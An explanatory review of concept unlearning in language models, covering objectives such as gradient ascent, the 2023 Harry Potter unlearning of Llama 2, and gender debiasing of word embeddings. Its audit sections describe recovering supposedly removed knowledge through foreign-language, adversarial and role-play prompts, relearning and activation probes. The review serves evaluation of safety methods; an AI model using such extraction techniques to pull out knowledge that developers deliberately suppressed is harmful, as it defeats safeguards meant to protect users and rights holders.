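# Concept unlearning in large language models: removing biased or harmful knowledge

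## What it means to make a language model unlearn a concept

Concept unlearning is the attempt to remove a whole subject or association from a trained language model while preserving its other abilities. The subject can be a person, a series of novels, or the part of virology that would help someone build a weapon. The association can be a stereotype, such as a tendency to continue a sentence about a nurse with "she" whatever the context. Developers use unlearning mostly because retraining the model from scratch without the unwanted material costs too much to repeat every time somebody finds a problem. It is hard to determine whether the cheaper procedures achieve the same result, partly because researchers use both "concept" and "unlearn" to mean different things.

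### Where a language model keeps what it has learned

A language model is a calculator of probabilities. It takes a stretch of text and gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of a word) a probability of coming next. Software around the model picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product. In the notation of Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, a question q receives the answer y with probability

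p(y | q) = p(y₁ | q) × p(y₂ | q, y₁) × p(y₃ | q, y₁, y₂) × …

In an invented example, the composer Maren Ostrow grew up in the town of Port Ellery, and a model's training texts mentioned this many times. After the words "Maren Ostrow grew up in", the model might give "Port" a probability of 0.90 and then "Ellery" a probability of 0.98, so the probability of the full answer is 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.88.

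The model computes the 0.88 from billions of stored numbers, called weights, and stores no sentence about Maren Ostrow. Training sets all the weights together. For each training text, an algorithm called gradient descent calculates in which direction to nudge every weight to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Texts about Port Ellery's harbour, other composers and tax law therefore all change the same weights.

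Researchers partly understand how a model retrieves a fact. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens the feed-forward (MLP) layer to a switchboard. The text activates certain features (roughly, "this is Maren Ostrow"), and the layer's weights connect them to others ("Port Ellery"). The same weights serve thousands of features, so a change meant for one connection can disturb others. There may also be several routes to one fact. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that models can store information redundantly across many components, and that the input affects which ones they use. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) states the same finding in its title.

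Some evidence points the other way. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports that in many cases a few neurons are enough to bring out behaviour that fits a particular entity. But the paper treats these neurons as access points to knowledge, so blocking them would presumably leave the knowledge itself in place. Stereotypes and fields of knowledge also have no single name to which an access point could be tied. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) still seems right in its practical conclusion that nobody can find one piece of information in a model's weights and delete it cleanly, like a row in a database.

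### From deleting records to deleting subjects

The word "unlearning" predates today's language models. *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* (Cao and Yang, 2015) used it for making a trained system run as if certain data had never existed. The European Union's highest court had recently ruled in favour of a "right to be forgotten", under which Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014. Cao and Yang's method rewrote a learning algorithm so that it depended on its training examples only through a small number of sums. An example could then be deleted by subtracting its share from each sum and recomputing the model. For a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took over a day. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has since given individuals a right to erasure. Machine-learning researchers often read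 it as covering trained models as well, though Bogen and colleagues consider that reading very much open to debate.

A large language model cannot be corrected by updating a short list of sums. Earlier exact methods generally break down in models with billions or trillions of weights, according to the survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026). Concepts add a difficulty that Cao and Yang did not face. An operator asked to delete one person's records has a list of them, but nobody can say which training texts are responsible for what a model knows about a person or an event. The original training texts are also often no longer accessible.

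Bogen and colleagues illustrate the problem with Spiderman and a model that generates images. Deleting every copyrighted picture of him from the training data would leave photographs of people dressed as him for Halloween, while deleting everything to do with comic books, spiders, and the colours red and blue would also remove a great deal of unrelated material. Every attempt at concept unlearning has to draw a line somewhere, and there is no obviously correct place for it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) ranks the targets by difficulty. Single training examples are relatively easy to deal with, knowledge spread over many texts is harder, and abilities that arise when a model combines several harmless pieces of knowledge are harder still.

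### What counts as a concept

The most exact definition comes from a group at the Japanese company NTT. Yamashita, Miura and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Unlearning for Large Language Models*, proposed to describe a concept as a piece of a knowledge graph, a network in which the nodes are entities and the edges are relations between them. Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets*, then gave the proposal a formal condition. Each fact becomes a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Maren Ostrow, grew up in, Port Ellery). The concept is the set U of all triples in which the target entity appears, as subject or as object. A model has unlearned the concept if, for every input x and every triple (s, r, o) in U,

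(s, r, o) ∉ g(x) ⇒ (s, r, o) ∉ g(x followed by the model's output),

where g is a function that extracts triples from a text. Put plainly, unless the prompt already contains a fact about the target, the prompt and the answer together must not contain it either. If someone asks who defeated Voldemort and the model answers "Harry Potter", the two together make up a triple that the prompt alone did not, and the model fails.

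Nobody can check this for every input, so Yamashita and colleagues test two special cases. Node unlearning means the model does not name the entity when given facts about it, and edge unlearning means it does not supply the right attribute when given the entity and a relation. For each test, they blank out the relevant words and ask the model to fill them in. They count only items the model got right before unlearning, so both scores start at 100%.

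The two tests can give very different results on one model. In an experiment on 30 real people, the researchers trained Mistral-7B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download and change), only against the triples. Edge accuracy, measured by asking for facts about a named person, fell to 23.9%. Node accuracy, measured by asking for the name that fits a description, fell only to 80.1%. The edge test alone would have made the unlearning look much more complete than it was.

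The definition has limits, some of them acknowledged in the original paper. It covers only facts that fit into triples, which leaves out procedural knowledge (how to do something), the kind that worries people about weapons. It also concerns only outputs, so a model that produces nothing but gibberish satisfies the condition, while a model that correctly guesses a fact it never saw violates it.

"Concept" has also meant a field of knowledge, such as virology. The facts in a field don't all concern one entity, and no one could write them all out as triples. Researchers therefore use a set of exam questions to represent the field, as with the multiple-choice WMDP test on biological, chemical and cyber risks, and treat a falling score as the sign of unlearning. Bogen and colleagues point out that such a score is a proxy. The questions only sample the field, so the score doesn't measure knowledge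 that no question covers.

An association such as a gender stereotype may not involve any false or dangerous statement to delete. Any single sentence in which a nurse is a woman is unobjectionable. The problem is that over thousands of sentences where the context gives no hint of gender, the model favors "she" over "he", say with probabilities of 0.80 and 0.10 (invented figures). The goal is a better balance, and driving the probability of "she" to zero would be a new fault. Barez and colleagues cite one attempt of this kind, in which Yu and colleagues (2023) identified the neurons most involved in biased predictions and retrained only those.

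Some researchers doubt that the concept itself is the right target. In *ConceptGuard*, Kale and Harris (2026) start from dual-use knowledge, which serves both harmful and beneficial ends. In their view, good unlearning would prevent harmful applications of cybersecurity techniques, for example, while preserving benign ones. This is much more selective than the triple definition, which requires removing every fact about the target.

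### The usual objective, and how it can wreck a model

Whatever the concept, most methods begin with two collections of text. The forget set holds the texts or questions that stand for what the model should lose, and the retain set holds those on which it should stay as it was. How well the model still does everything it was not meant to lose is its utility. In their survey, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the common objective as a sum to minimise:

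J = λ_f · L_f + λ_r · L_r + γ · Ω

L_f penalizes the model for still having the unwanted material, L_r is the model's ordinary loss on the retain set, and the optional Ω penalizes moving far from the original weights. The λs and γ set how much each term counts.

Training minimises the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual text. For Maren Ostrow's home town, a probability of 0.88 means a loss of 0.13. The simplest choice of L_f is the negative of the loss on the forget set, so minimising J raises that loss and lowers the probability of the unwanted text. Researchers call this gradient ascent because it moves the weights in the direction that increases the loss. They hope it will roughly undo the effect of training on the forget set.

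One problem with gradient ascent is that the loss has no upper limit. It is 4.6 when the correct token has a probability of 0.01, 9.2 at one in ten thousand, and 13.8 at one in a million. A model computes a raw score for each token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the slope of the log-probability with respect to the correct token's own score is 1 − p. Ordinary training settles down because p approaches 1 and the slope approaches 0, but gradient ascent pushes p towards 0, so the slope approaches 1 and stays there. The procedure therefore keeps pushing at full strength against a fact that the model already fails to produce, and because the weights are shared, this also damages the rest of what the model has learned.

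Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, called the result catastrophic collapse. They used TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. They fine-tuned a model on the biographies (that is, trained a finished model further on a small, chosen set of texts) and then tried to make it unlearn some of them. Under plain gradient ascent, the model's utility quickly fell to zero. Forgetting quality, measured against a model that had never trained on the deleted authors, improved briefly and then dropped too, and by the end the model was producing gibberish.

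Yamashita and colleagues found much the same with real people. Gradient ascent on encyclopedia-style texts about a person brought Mistral-7B to 0% on both the node and the edge test. It also cut accuracy on people who were not targets to 9.3% and 12.4%, and lowered the average over seven general benchmarks from 62.2% to 45.0%. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2025) note in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* that it is easy to destroy the model and also easy to erase nothing.

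The most common remedy is the retain term L_r. It helps, but it can only penalise damage that shows up on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues changed the forget term instead. Their loss for an answer is (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β), where p₀ is the answer's probability in the original model and β is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a factor that approaches zero as p drops far below p₀, so an answer that is already improbable stops producing large updates.

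Yamashita and colleagues kept gradient ascent but changed the texts they applied it to. They had the model write its own triples and explanations about the target, and in the triples they lowered the probability of only the words that state the attribute. Scores on both tests were again 0%, while accuracy on other people held at 69.8% and 84.0% and general performance at 59.1%. Their algorithm has no retain term, which suggests that a well-chosen forget set matters at least as much as an elaborate formula. However, the generated triples covered only 38% of the target facts that the model had known in the test. The remaining facts also disappeared from its answers, and it is unclear from the scores whether they were removed from the weights or only became harder to reach.

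None of these changes fully fixes a further weakness, which is that making one answer less likely does not determine what the model outputs instead. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishable Deletion* that the lost probability can go anywhere, including to nonsense or to a confident but made-up answer, and that lowering the probability of particular answer tokens is not the same as removing the knowledge behind them.

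### Three standards of success

The easiest standard to test is that the model no longer produces the material. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this behavioural suppression and places most gradient-based methods at that level. Suppressed knowledge is still in the weights but no longer appears in ordinary answers, so testing outputs alone cannot show whether a fact has been suppressed or is absent.

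Another standard is that the model should behave like one that never trained on the forget set. Cong and colleagues express this as an equation in which the unlearned model's probabilities, for every prompt of interest, equal those of a model trained only on the retained data. Xu and colleagues give a stricter version, exact unlearning, which requires the procedure to produce weights with the same statistical distribution as retraining would, so agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough.

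This standard sometimes requires the model to keep answering. Suppose a never-trained model would give an answer a probability of 0.30 because other, acceptable texts support it, but the unlearned model gives it only 0.01. By a bound that Cong and colleagues prove, the total variation distance between the two models (the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers) is then at least 0.29, so the method has unlearned too much. A model that always refuses fails for the same reason, except where the never-trained model would also refuse.

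The comparison is awkward for real concepts, because training the reference model requires a list of what to leave out, which is the Spiderman problem again. Fictitious authors are useful partly because researchers know exactly which texts introduced them. The comparison can also be too lenient for safety purposes. Bogen and colleagues note that a model retrained without any text containing a particular phone number may still generate that number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Barez and colleagues make a more worrying version of this point, that a model may rebuild a dangerous ability from the harmless knowledge it kept.

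The most demanding standard applies to the model's weights as well as its behaviour. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) states the ideal in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The mutual information between the unlearned weights and the forget set should approach zero. Removal, in this sense, means that the knowledge can no longer be recovered from the weights. In practice, researchers do not compute mutual information for a large model but try to recover the knowledge instead. Residual knowledge is whatever they recover, together with anything the model still shows openly. A failed attempt is evidence of removal, and the evidence is stronger when the attempt was more thorough.

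Usage of "unlearning" and related terms varies, which causes confusion. Bogen and colleagues reserve "removal" for taking the influence of listed training data out of a model, typically by retraining it without that data. After removal in this sense, a model can still produce the unwanted content.

### Why a refusal is not unlearning

Developers also keep models from discussing dangerous subjects by training them to refuse. They fine-tune the model on sensitive questions paired with a stock reply, such as "I can't help with that." This changes the model's outputs but is not meant to change its knowledge. Refusing also depends on keeping some of that knowledge, since a system has to recognise a subject to decline it. Bogen and colleagues observe that a filter meant to block pictures of Spiderman must have learned what Spiderman looks like.

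The case for unlearning, Kale and Harris argue, is that adversarial prompts can get round a refusal, whereas unlearning aims to remove the capability itself. This difference should matter most for open-weight models, where anyone can train the refusals away. Kale and Harris still call unlearning a candidate rather than a settled solution, because there is evidence that current methods may only obscure what they are meant to delete.

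The boundary between unlearning and refusal is less clear in the literature. Several published unlearning methods fine-tune a model to answer "I don't know" to questions from the forget set. Xu and colleagues hold that refusal alone does not establish removal, and this should apply even to methods whose inventors call them unlearning. Gradient ascent does not train the model to refuse, but it too may only suppress the knowledge rather than remove it.

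### One fact in three wordings

The example of Maren Ostrow shows how that can happen. Suppose the forget set contains only one sentence about her, "Maren Ostrow grew up in Port Ellery," and a developer applies gradient ascent until the model almost never answers "Port Ellery" when asked where she grew up. The figures below are invented.

| Prompt and answer | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Model never trained on her |
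|---|---|---|---|
| "Maren Ostrow grew up in" → Port Ellery | 0.88 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| "Visitors to Maren Ostrow's childhood home take the train to" → Port Ellery | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.01 |
| "The best-known composer from Port Ellery is" → Maren Ostrow | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.001 |

The loss on the forget set's wording has risen from 0.13 to 6.2, and a developer who tests only that wording will report success. But a user who asks about the train gets the right answer more than half the time. This is form-dependence, which means that the unlearning works for the wording or task used in training but fails for others. The model also fails the node test in the third row.

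Every row differs from the never-trained model, even the one that looks like a success. In that row the probability is one fifth of the never-trained model's, and someone comparing the two models could infer from the gap that the developer wanted to remove this fact. The last two rows show that the fact is still in the weights, since the model could not give those answers without it.

The obvious fix is to add the train journey and a hundred other wordings to the forget set, though this can remove too much. Cong and colleagues explain that narrow suppression lets knowledge leak through paraphrases, while broad suppression also removes knowledge that the retained texts support. If the developer adds every sentence that mentions Port Ellery, the values in the second and third rows will probably fall, but the model will probably also be less able to tell a traveller when the ferry leaves.

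## Harry Potter: the first attempt to remove a whole subject

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) was the first published attempt to remove a whole subject, the Harry Potter novels, from a language model. Eldan and Russinovich, both at Microsoft, were mainly concerned with copyright. They used the seven-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Training it had taken Meta more than 184,000 GPU-hours, so retraining it without the books was impractical.

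Eldan and Russinovich wanted the model to behave as if it had trained on everything except the novels. Gradient ascent looked unpromising because most words in a novel have little to do with its plot. In their example, a character says "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry". Making "Harry" less probable there mostly damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves. And a model that learns not to name Ron as Harry's best friend will name Hermione instead. They therefore tried to replace each unwanted word with the word that a model with no knowledge of the books would have predicted, which they called the generic prediction.

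### Making the generic predictions

They had no such model, so they approximated its predictions in two ways. In one, they trained a copy of Llama 2 further on the forget set, which consisted of the novels (2.1 million tokens) and another million tokens of machine-written discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. This "reinforced" copy brought up Harry Potter with very little prompting. Given "His best friends were", with no hint of the books, it continued with Ron and Hermione. If the reinforced copy gave a word a higher score than the original model did, the word was probably specific to the novels.

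A formula turns the comparison into a prediction. Writing v for the list of raw scores that a model gives to all possible next tokens,

v_generic = v_baseline − α · ReLU(v_reinforced − v_baseline)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the formula lowers the scores of tokens that rose and leaves the others unchanged. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. In an invented example, the original model scores "Harry" 8 and "John" 7 after "He had a scar on his forehead. His name was", and the reinforced copy scores them 9 and 6.5. "Harry" rose by 1, so its score drops to 8 − 5 × 1 = 3. "John" fell, so it stays at 7 and becomes the generic prediction.

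This method fails when the extra training changes the ranking of two words that are both specific to Harry Potter. If the original model scores "Ron" highest and the reinforced copy scores "Hermione" highest, only the score for "Hermione" is reduced, and the supposedly generic prediction is still "Ron". The method also does little when the original model already gives a name such a high score that further training hardly changes it.

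The other approximation was to swap the names. Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 passages from the forget set and asked it to list expressions specific to the books, with an ordinary substitute for each. The resulting dictionary had about 1,500 entries, in which Harry became Jon, Hogwarts became Mystic Academy and Quidditch became Skyball. They then ran the original Llama 2 on the translated text and used its predictions for Jon to estimate what a model that had never been trained on the books would predict for Harry.

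The model had to lose the link between Harry Potter and magic. Renaming Harry inside the model would have been simpler but useless, since anyone could translate the names back. Swapping names also makes the training text inconsistent. A character called Harry ends up saying "Hi, my name is Jon", and models trained on such text contradicted themselves. Eldan and Russinovich therefore left each name out of the training after its first appearance in a block of text, and lowered the scores of substitutes for names that had already appeared.

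The final procedure combines both approximations. The original model's scores on the translated text replace v_baseline in the formula, and the reinforced copy's scores come from the untranslated text. The token with the highest combined score becomes the label. During fine-tuning, the model receives the real sentences from the novels and learns to predict these labels. In one passage where the characters point their wands into every nook, the label for "wands" was "gaze".

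About 150 steps of this were enough. Eldan and Russinovich report about one GPU-hour of compute in their abstract, but half an hour on four GPUs, or two GPU-hours, in their introduction. Training the reinforced copy presumably took additional compute. Either figure is negligible compared with 184,000 GPU-hours.

### Scores before and after

"Who's Harry Potter? Approximate Unlearning in LLMs" used Familiarity as its main measure. The model completed 300 prompts based on random passages from the books, and GPT-4 graded the completions. A completion with a name or detail unique to Harry Potter earned a full point, and one that brought up wizards and fantasy without a cue earned a fifth of a point. If every point came from unique details, the original model's average of 0.290 would correspond to 87 such completions out of 300, and the final 0.007 to about two. A second version added up the probability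 that the model gave, in 30 prompts, to next words that would reveal knowledge of the books.

| Measure | Original Llama 2 | After 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, from completions | 0.290 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, from probabilities | 0.244 | 0.006 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 0.440 | 0.414 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 0.744 | 0.724 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.807 | 0.796 |
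| HellaSwag (choosing a likely continuation) | 0.577 | 0.557 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.338 | 0.328 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0.767 | 0.760 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 0.663 | 0.657 |

Scores fell on every general benchmark, but by no more than 2.6 points. Unlearning also changed how the model completed prompts about Harry Potter. The original model finished "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, while the unlearned model finished it with "a talking cat and a dragon." The probability of "magic" following "Harry Potter studies" fell from 0.22 to zero.

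Both parts of the method contributed. Swapping names without the reinforced copy could reach the same Familiarity score, but it reduced utility more (to 0.54 on HellaSwag, for example). The reinforced copy alone had no effect on answers to basic prompts, such as the one about Harry's best friends.

Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks. The model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools, and still recognized the wizards' insult "Mudblood". They thought the leaks revealed nothing beyond what is on Wikipedia, and suspected that they came from material outside the forget set, such as texts about merchandise and the theme park. They also said that their tests might miss hidden knowledge, and published the model so that others could look for it.

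### Right answers under the wrong title

Within weeks, others began checking whether the unlearned model still knew the books. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) reports an audit that used a method for telling whether a model was trained on a given text, based on the words in the text to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. The auditors cut the first four novels into about 1,000 passages and found 188 on which the unlearned model and the original scored almost the same. They then had the unlearned model continue each of these passages 20 times from its opening 200 words. GPT-4 judged 5.3% of the continuations to be close to the real story. This rate overstates how much of the novels the model could continue, because the auditors tested only passages they had picked out as suspicious.

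Answers to plain questions revealed more. The model correctly explained that the spell "Alohomora" unlocks doors, but placed it in a "Magic for Good" series by John G. Hartness. It also correctly said that a dragon guards the vaults at Gringotts, but called the series Harry Roper. Shostack (2024), in *The Boy Who Survived*, got similar results on a home computer with ten simple prompts, two of which led the model to name Harry Potter. In one answer, the model defined a "muggle" as a non-magical person in the Harry Potter books "by Terry Pratchett". Ten prompts are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they took no special skill. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes the same behaviour three years after the release. Without any mention of the series, the model gave the rules of Quidditch, including the term "Quaffle", and attributed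 the game to Pratchett's *Discworld*.

So the facts often survived under different names, perhaps as one should expect from training on swapped names. In examples from *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), the model also falsely claimed that J. K. Rowling did not write the series, that the series did not exist, and that *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* was a mystery novel by Chris Moriarty. A model that had never trained on the books might also invent an author, but it would be unlikely to guess what Alohomora does.

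### The eight tests

The most systematic examination of the released model is *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Lynch and colleagues first measured Familiarity, on which the unlearned model scored 0.09, 77% below the original. Eldan and Russinovich's numbers imply a fall of almost 98%. The grading may explain some of the difference, since Lynch and colleagues used GPT-4 for all of it, whereas Eldan and Russinovich had found GPT-4 inaccurate and checked their final completions by hand.

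Several tests tried to push Familiarity back up. With prompts in Spanish and Russian, the unlearned model still scored below the original, which suggests that the unlearning carried over to other languages. However, the original also scored poorly in those languages, so there was little room for a difference. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that direct questions in Russian easily drew correct facts from the unlearned model, including the author's name. Adversarial prompts raised Familiarity modestly, as did adding either the opening lines of the first novel or a summary of the series that left out the answers.

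Lynch and colleagues also ran a relearning test, which fine-tunes an unlearned model to see whether it regains the lost knowledge faster or more fully than it would learn new knowledge. After training on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, all from the first three novels, the unlearned model came close to the original model's starting score. The original model stayed ahead when trained on the same sentences. The sentences themselves teach a good deal about Harry Potter, which weakens the result as evidence that the unlearned model had kept hidden knowledge. The natural comparison would have been a model that had never trained on the books.

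Lynch and colleagues identified a weakness in all of these tests. A completion scores on Familiarity only if it contains terms typical of Harry Potter, which the fine-tuning had trained the model to avoid. The researchers therefore wrote 1,239 trivia questions. In one version, the model only had to choose between A and B, so it could answer correctly without using any words from the books. The gap between the original and unlearned models was much smaller on this version. When the model had to answer in a sentence, the unlearned model did better than the original.

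In another test, Lynch and colleagues looked for the answers in the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as it processes a text. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict from the activations which of two answers is correct. The probes worked as well on the unlearned model as on the original for easy questions, and only slightly worse for hard ones. The hard questions deserve more weight because the wrong options in the easy ones were less plausible and less connected with Harry Potter, so a reader could sometimes rule them out without knowing the books.

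Lynch and colleagues told the original Llama 2 to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter. This lowered the model's Familiarity, but by less than Eldan and Russinovich's unlearning did. *I'm not familiar with the name Harry Potter*, however, reports that simple prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged, can give results comparable to fine-tuning.

The last test measured side effects. The model became less familiar with four of five related subjects, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. Eldan and Russinovich's general benchmarks could not have shown this. Losing knowledge of English mythology is plainly damage, but it is less clear whether the films belong to the subject being removed, as with the Spiderman costumes.

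### Newer models and newer methods

The method works less well on stronger models. In *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, To and Le (2025) applied it to four models and measured how often ordinary prompts drew at least one correct Harry Potter reference. The rate fell from 32.7% to zero on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, but only from 69.7% to 15.5% on the 13-billion version and from 54.6% to 22.7% on Llama 3.1 8B. The fourth model, OPT-2.7B, gave no references even before unlearning. Automatically optimised prompts raised the rates on all four unlearned models, to as much as 67.3%, but To and Le give no figures for the original models on those prompts.

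To and Le's experiment also shows why the 2023 name-swapping method attracted so much interest. Name-swapping lowered Llama 2 7B's average accuracy on nine benchmarks only from 57.7% to 57.5%, whereas gradient ascent and negative preference optimization left the models unable to write usable text.

Newer methods do better on direct questions. *CALIBURN* (2026) reports that a score for Harry Potter knowledge fell from 39.99 to 0.74, while the score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 60.45 to 59.10. The forgetting also withstood a role-play prompt meant to extract answers. This is real progress in stopping a model from giving answers with little loss of general knowledge, but the 2023 model also appeared to have forgotten the books in its first output test. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the real goal. It describes training a model so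 that Harry Potter knowledge collects in a part that developers can switch off. With that part off, the model matched one retrained without the books, and its continuation of the first novel's opening sentence turned into text about a city council meeting. This method requires planning before training, so it could not have helped with Llama 2.

The conclusion remains that the 2023 model suppressed much of its Harry Potter knowledge without removing it. Researchers now use Harry Potter as a standard example of something language models know. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) compared activations for questions about Harry Potter with activations for questions about invented authors, and could tell the two apart in all ten models they tested. They also applied five other unlearning methods to three subjects, including Harry Potter. When a model's activations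 more closely resembled those for unknown subjects, less knowledge could be recovered by putting examples in the prompt, with a moderate correlation of about −0.5.

### A narrower target and a wider one

In *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later proposed a narrower target, removing only what a document says about one entity and keeping everything else in it. Their example is Wilhelm Wattenbach, a nineteenth-century German historian born in Rantzau. Unlearning should remove his birthplace from the model but keep the fact that Rantzau is in Holstein. Replacing only his name in the text achieves this, because the other names keep their usual associations.

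Liu and colleagues also explained why swapping works at all. What a model knows about Wattenbach, E, influences both the text it reads, X, and the continuation it expects, Y. To take that influence out, one can average over all the lives he might have had:

p(Y | do(X = x)) = Σₑ p(Y | X = x, E = e) · p(E = e)

Here do(X = x) means fixing the input by hand, and each e is a different set of facts about Wattenbach. The model cannot generate these sets directly, but it will supply one if given the same sentence with another person's name. On this account, Eldan and Russinovich had used a single term of the sum. Liu and colleagues averaged over 20 names and changed the substitute's name back to Wattenbach's in the output, which stopped the model from switching to a different person halfway through.

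They tested this on 100 real people and on TOFU's fictitious authors. With the revised method, the model responded that it lacked the information in more than 90% of its answers about the real people, and the method clearly outperformed their reconstruction of the original. Using more names led to fewer invented facts, but using a single name gave a closer match to a model that had never seen the TOFU authors. They did not test the method on Harry Potter. They excluded celebrities from the real people because knowledge about them is linked to so much else that removing it would damage the model, and few people are linked to as much in the training data as Harry Potter.

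*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, argues that a single fact is too narrow a target. A model may stop reporting that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retain the facts that Arthur and Molly are the parents of both. The paper counts a fact as unlearned only if the model's confidence in it is below a threshold and every chain of facts that implies it contains at least one fact that is also below the threshold. Here, one chain runs through Arthur and another through Molly, so breaking both requires removing only one parental fact from each. The method searches for such chains and breaks them by removing the set of facts in which the model has the least total confidence, to try to preserve as much other knowledge as possible. In Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, both far larger than the 2023 model, facts removed on their own were still easy to infer from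 those that remained.

### A subject with its own vocabulary

Eldan and Russinovich suspected that they had chosen a favourable case. The novels are full of names and expressions that occur nowhere else, and GPT-4 had learned them well enough to compile the dictionary. Many of the facts also fit the triples that Yamashita and colleagues use to define a concept, and researchers can publish the questions and answers without endangering anyone. But the distinctive vocabulary made the first test too easy, because a model could pass with a score close to zero by avoiding the names.

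Eldan and Russinovich doubted that the method would work on non-fiction, which has fewer unique terms and more abstract ideas. A laboratory procedure could still be usable after someone renamed everything in it. A stereotype has hardly any distinctive terms to put in the dictionary. The words that link nurses to women include "she" and "her", which are necessary in almost everything else the model writes.

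## Gender as a direction: erasing it from a model's internal representations

Researchers can change the numbers that a language model computes from words, though they cannot remove words such as "she" and "her" from the model. They began with word embeddings, tables that give every word a fixed list of numbers called a vector. A program learns the vectors from which words appear near each other in a large collection of text, so words with similar uses end up with similar vectors. Researchers usually measure similarity with the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results.

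The differences between vectors also carry meaning. "Man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", so a program can solve analogies by adding and subtracting vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) found the title's analogy in a popular embedding with 300 numbers per word, which Google had trained on news articles. The same arithmetic completed "father is to doctor as mother is to" with "nurse".

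### Taking out one direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and calculated the difference between the two words' vectors in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, but one direction accounted for most of the variation among them, and the researchers called it the gender direction, g. It combines many of the 300 numbers in a word's vector, whereas some researchers look for concepts in single neurons.

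If g has length one, the inner product w · g gives the amount of gender in a word's vector w. Projecting the direction out means subtracting that amount and rescaling the vector to its old length of one:

w′ = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

In an invented embedding with only two numbers per word, let the gender direction g be (1, 0) and "nurse" be (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the gender component from "nurse" leaves (0, 0.8), which rescales to (0, 1). "Nurse" is now equally close to (1, 0) and (−1, 0).

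Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction only from words that ought to be neutral. They kept it in words like "queen", which they identified with a list of 218 gendered words that a classifier extended to 6,449. They also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that a neutral word like "babysit" was equally close to both. Most crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the change, and 6% afterwards. The embedding now completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician" instead of "nurse", but it still paired ovarian cancer with prostate cancer. Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by at most 0.4 points.

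The paper also describes a subtler, indirect bias between words that are not gendered by definition. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and by the paper's own measure, gender explained 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball". Debiasing moved "receptionist" down the list of occupations near "softball", but without a ground truth the researchers could not tell how much indirect bias remained.

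### Lipstick on a pig

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that a great deal of gender information remained in debiased word embeddings. They examined the embedding of Bolukbasi and colleagues and another called GN-GloVe, whose training concentrates gender in the last number of each vector so that users can drop it. They excluded words like "mother" and picked the 500 most female and 500 most male words in the original embeddings. A clustering algorithm then sorted the debiased vectors of these words into two groups without seeing any labels. In another test, they trained a classifier on the genders of 1,000 strongly biased words and had it predict those of 4,000 others. Guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

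| Accuracy in recovering a word's original gender bias | Ordinary embedding | Debiased embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, Bolukbasi and colleagues | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Clustering, GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, Bolukbasi and colleagues | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Classifier, GN-GloVe | 98.65% | 96.53% |

The projection changed how each word related to "he" and "she" but hardly affected how the words related to one another. "Nurse" was no longer nearer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", because these words had all lost the same component and were still alike in most of the others. A program that screens CVs could therefore still learn to prefer men by relying on stereotypically male words, without using the gender direction.

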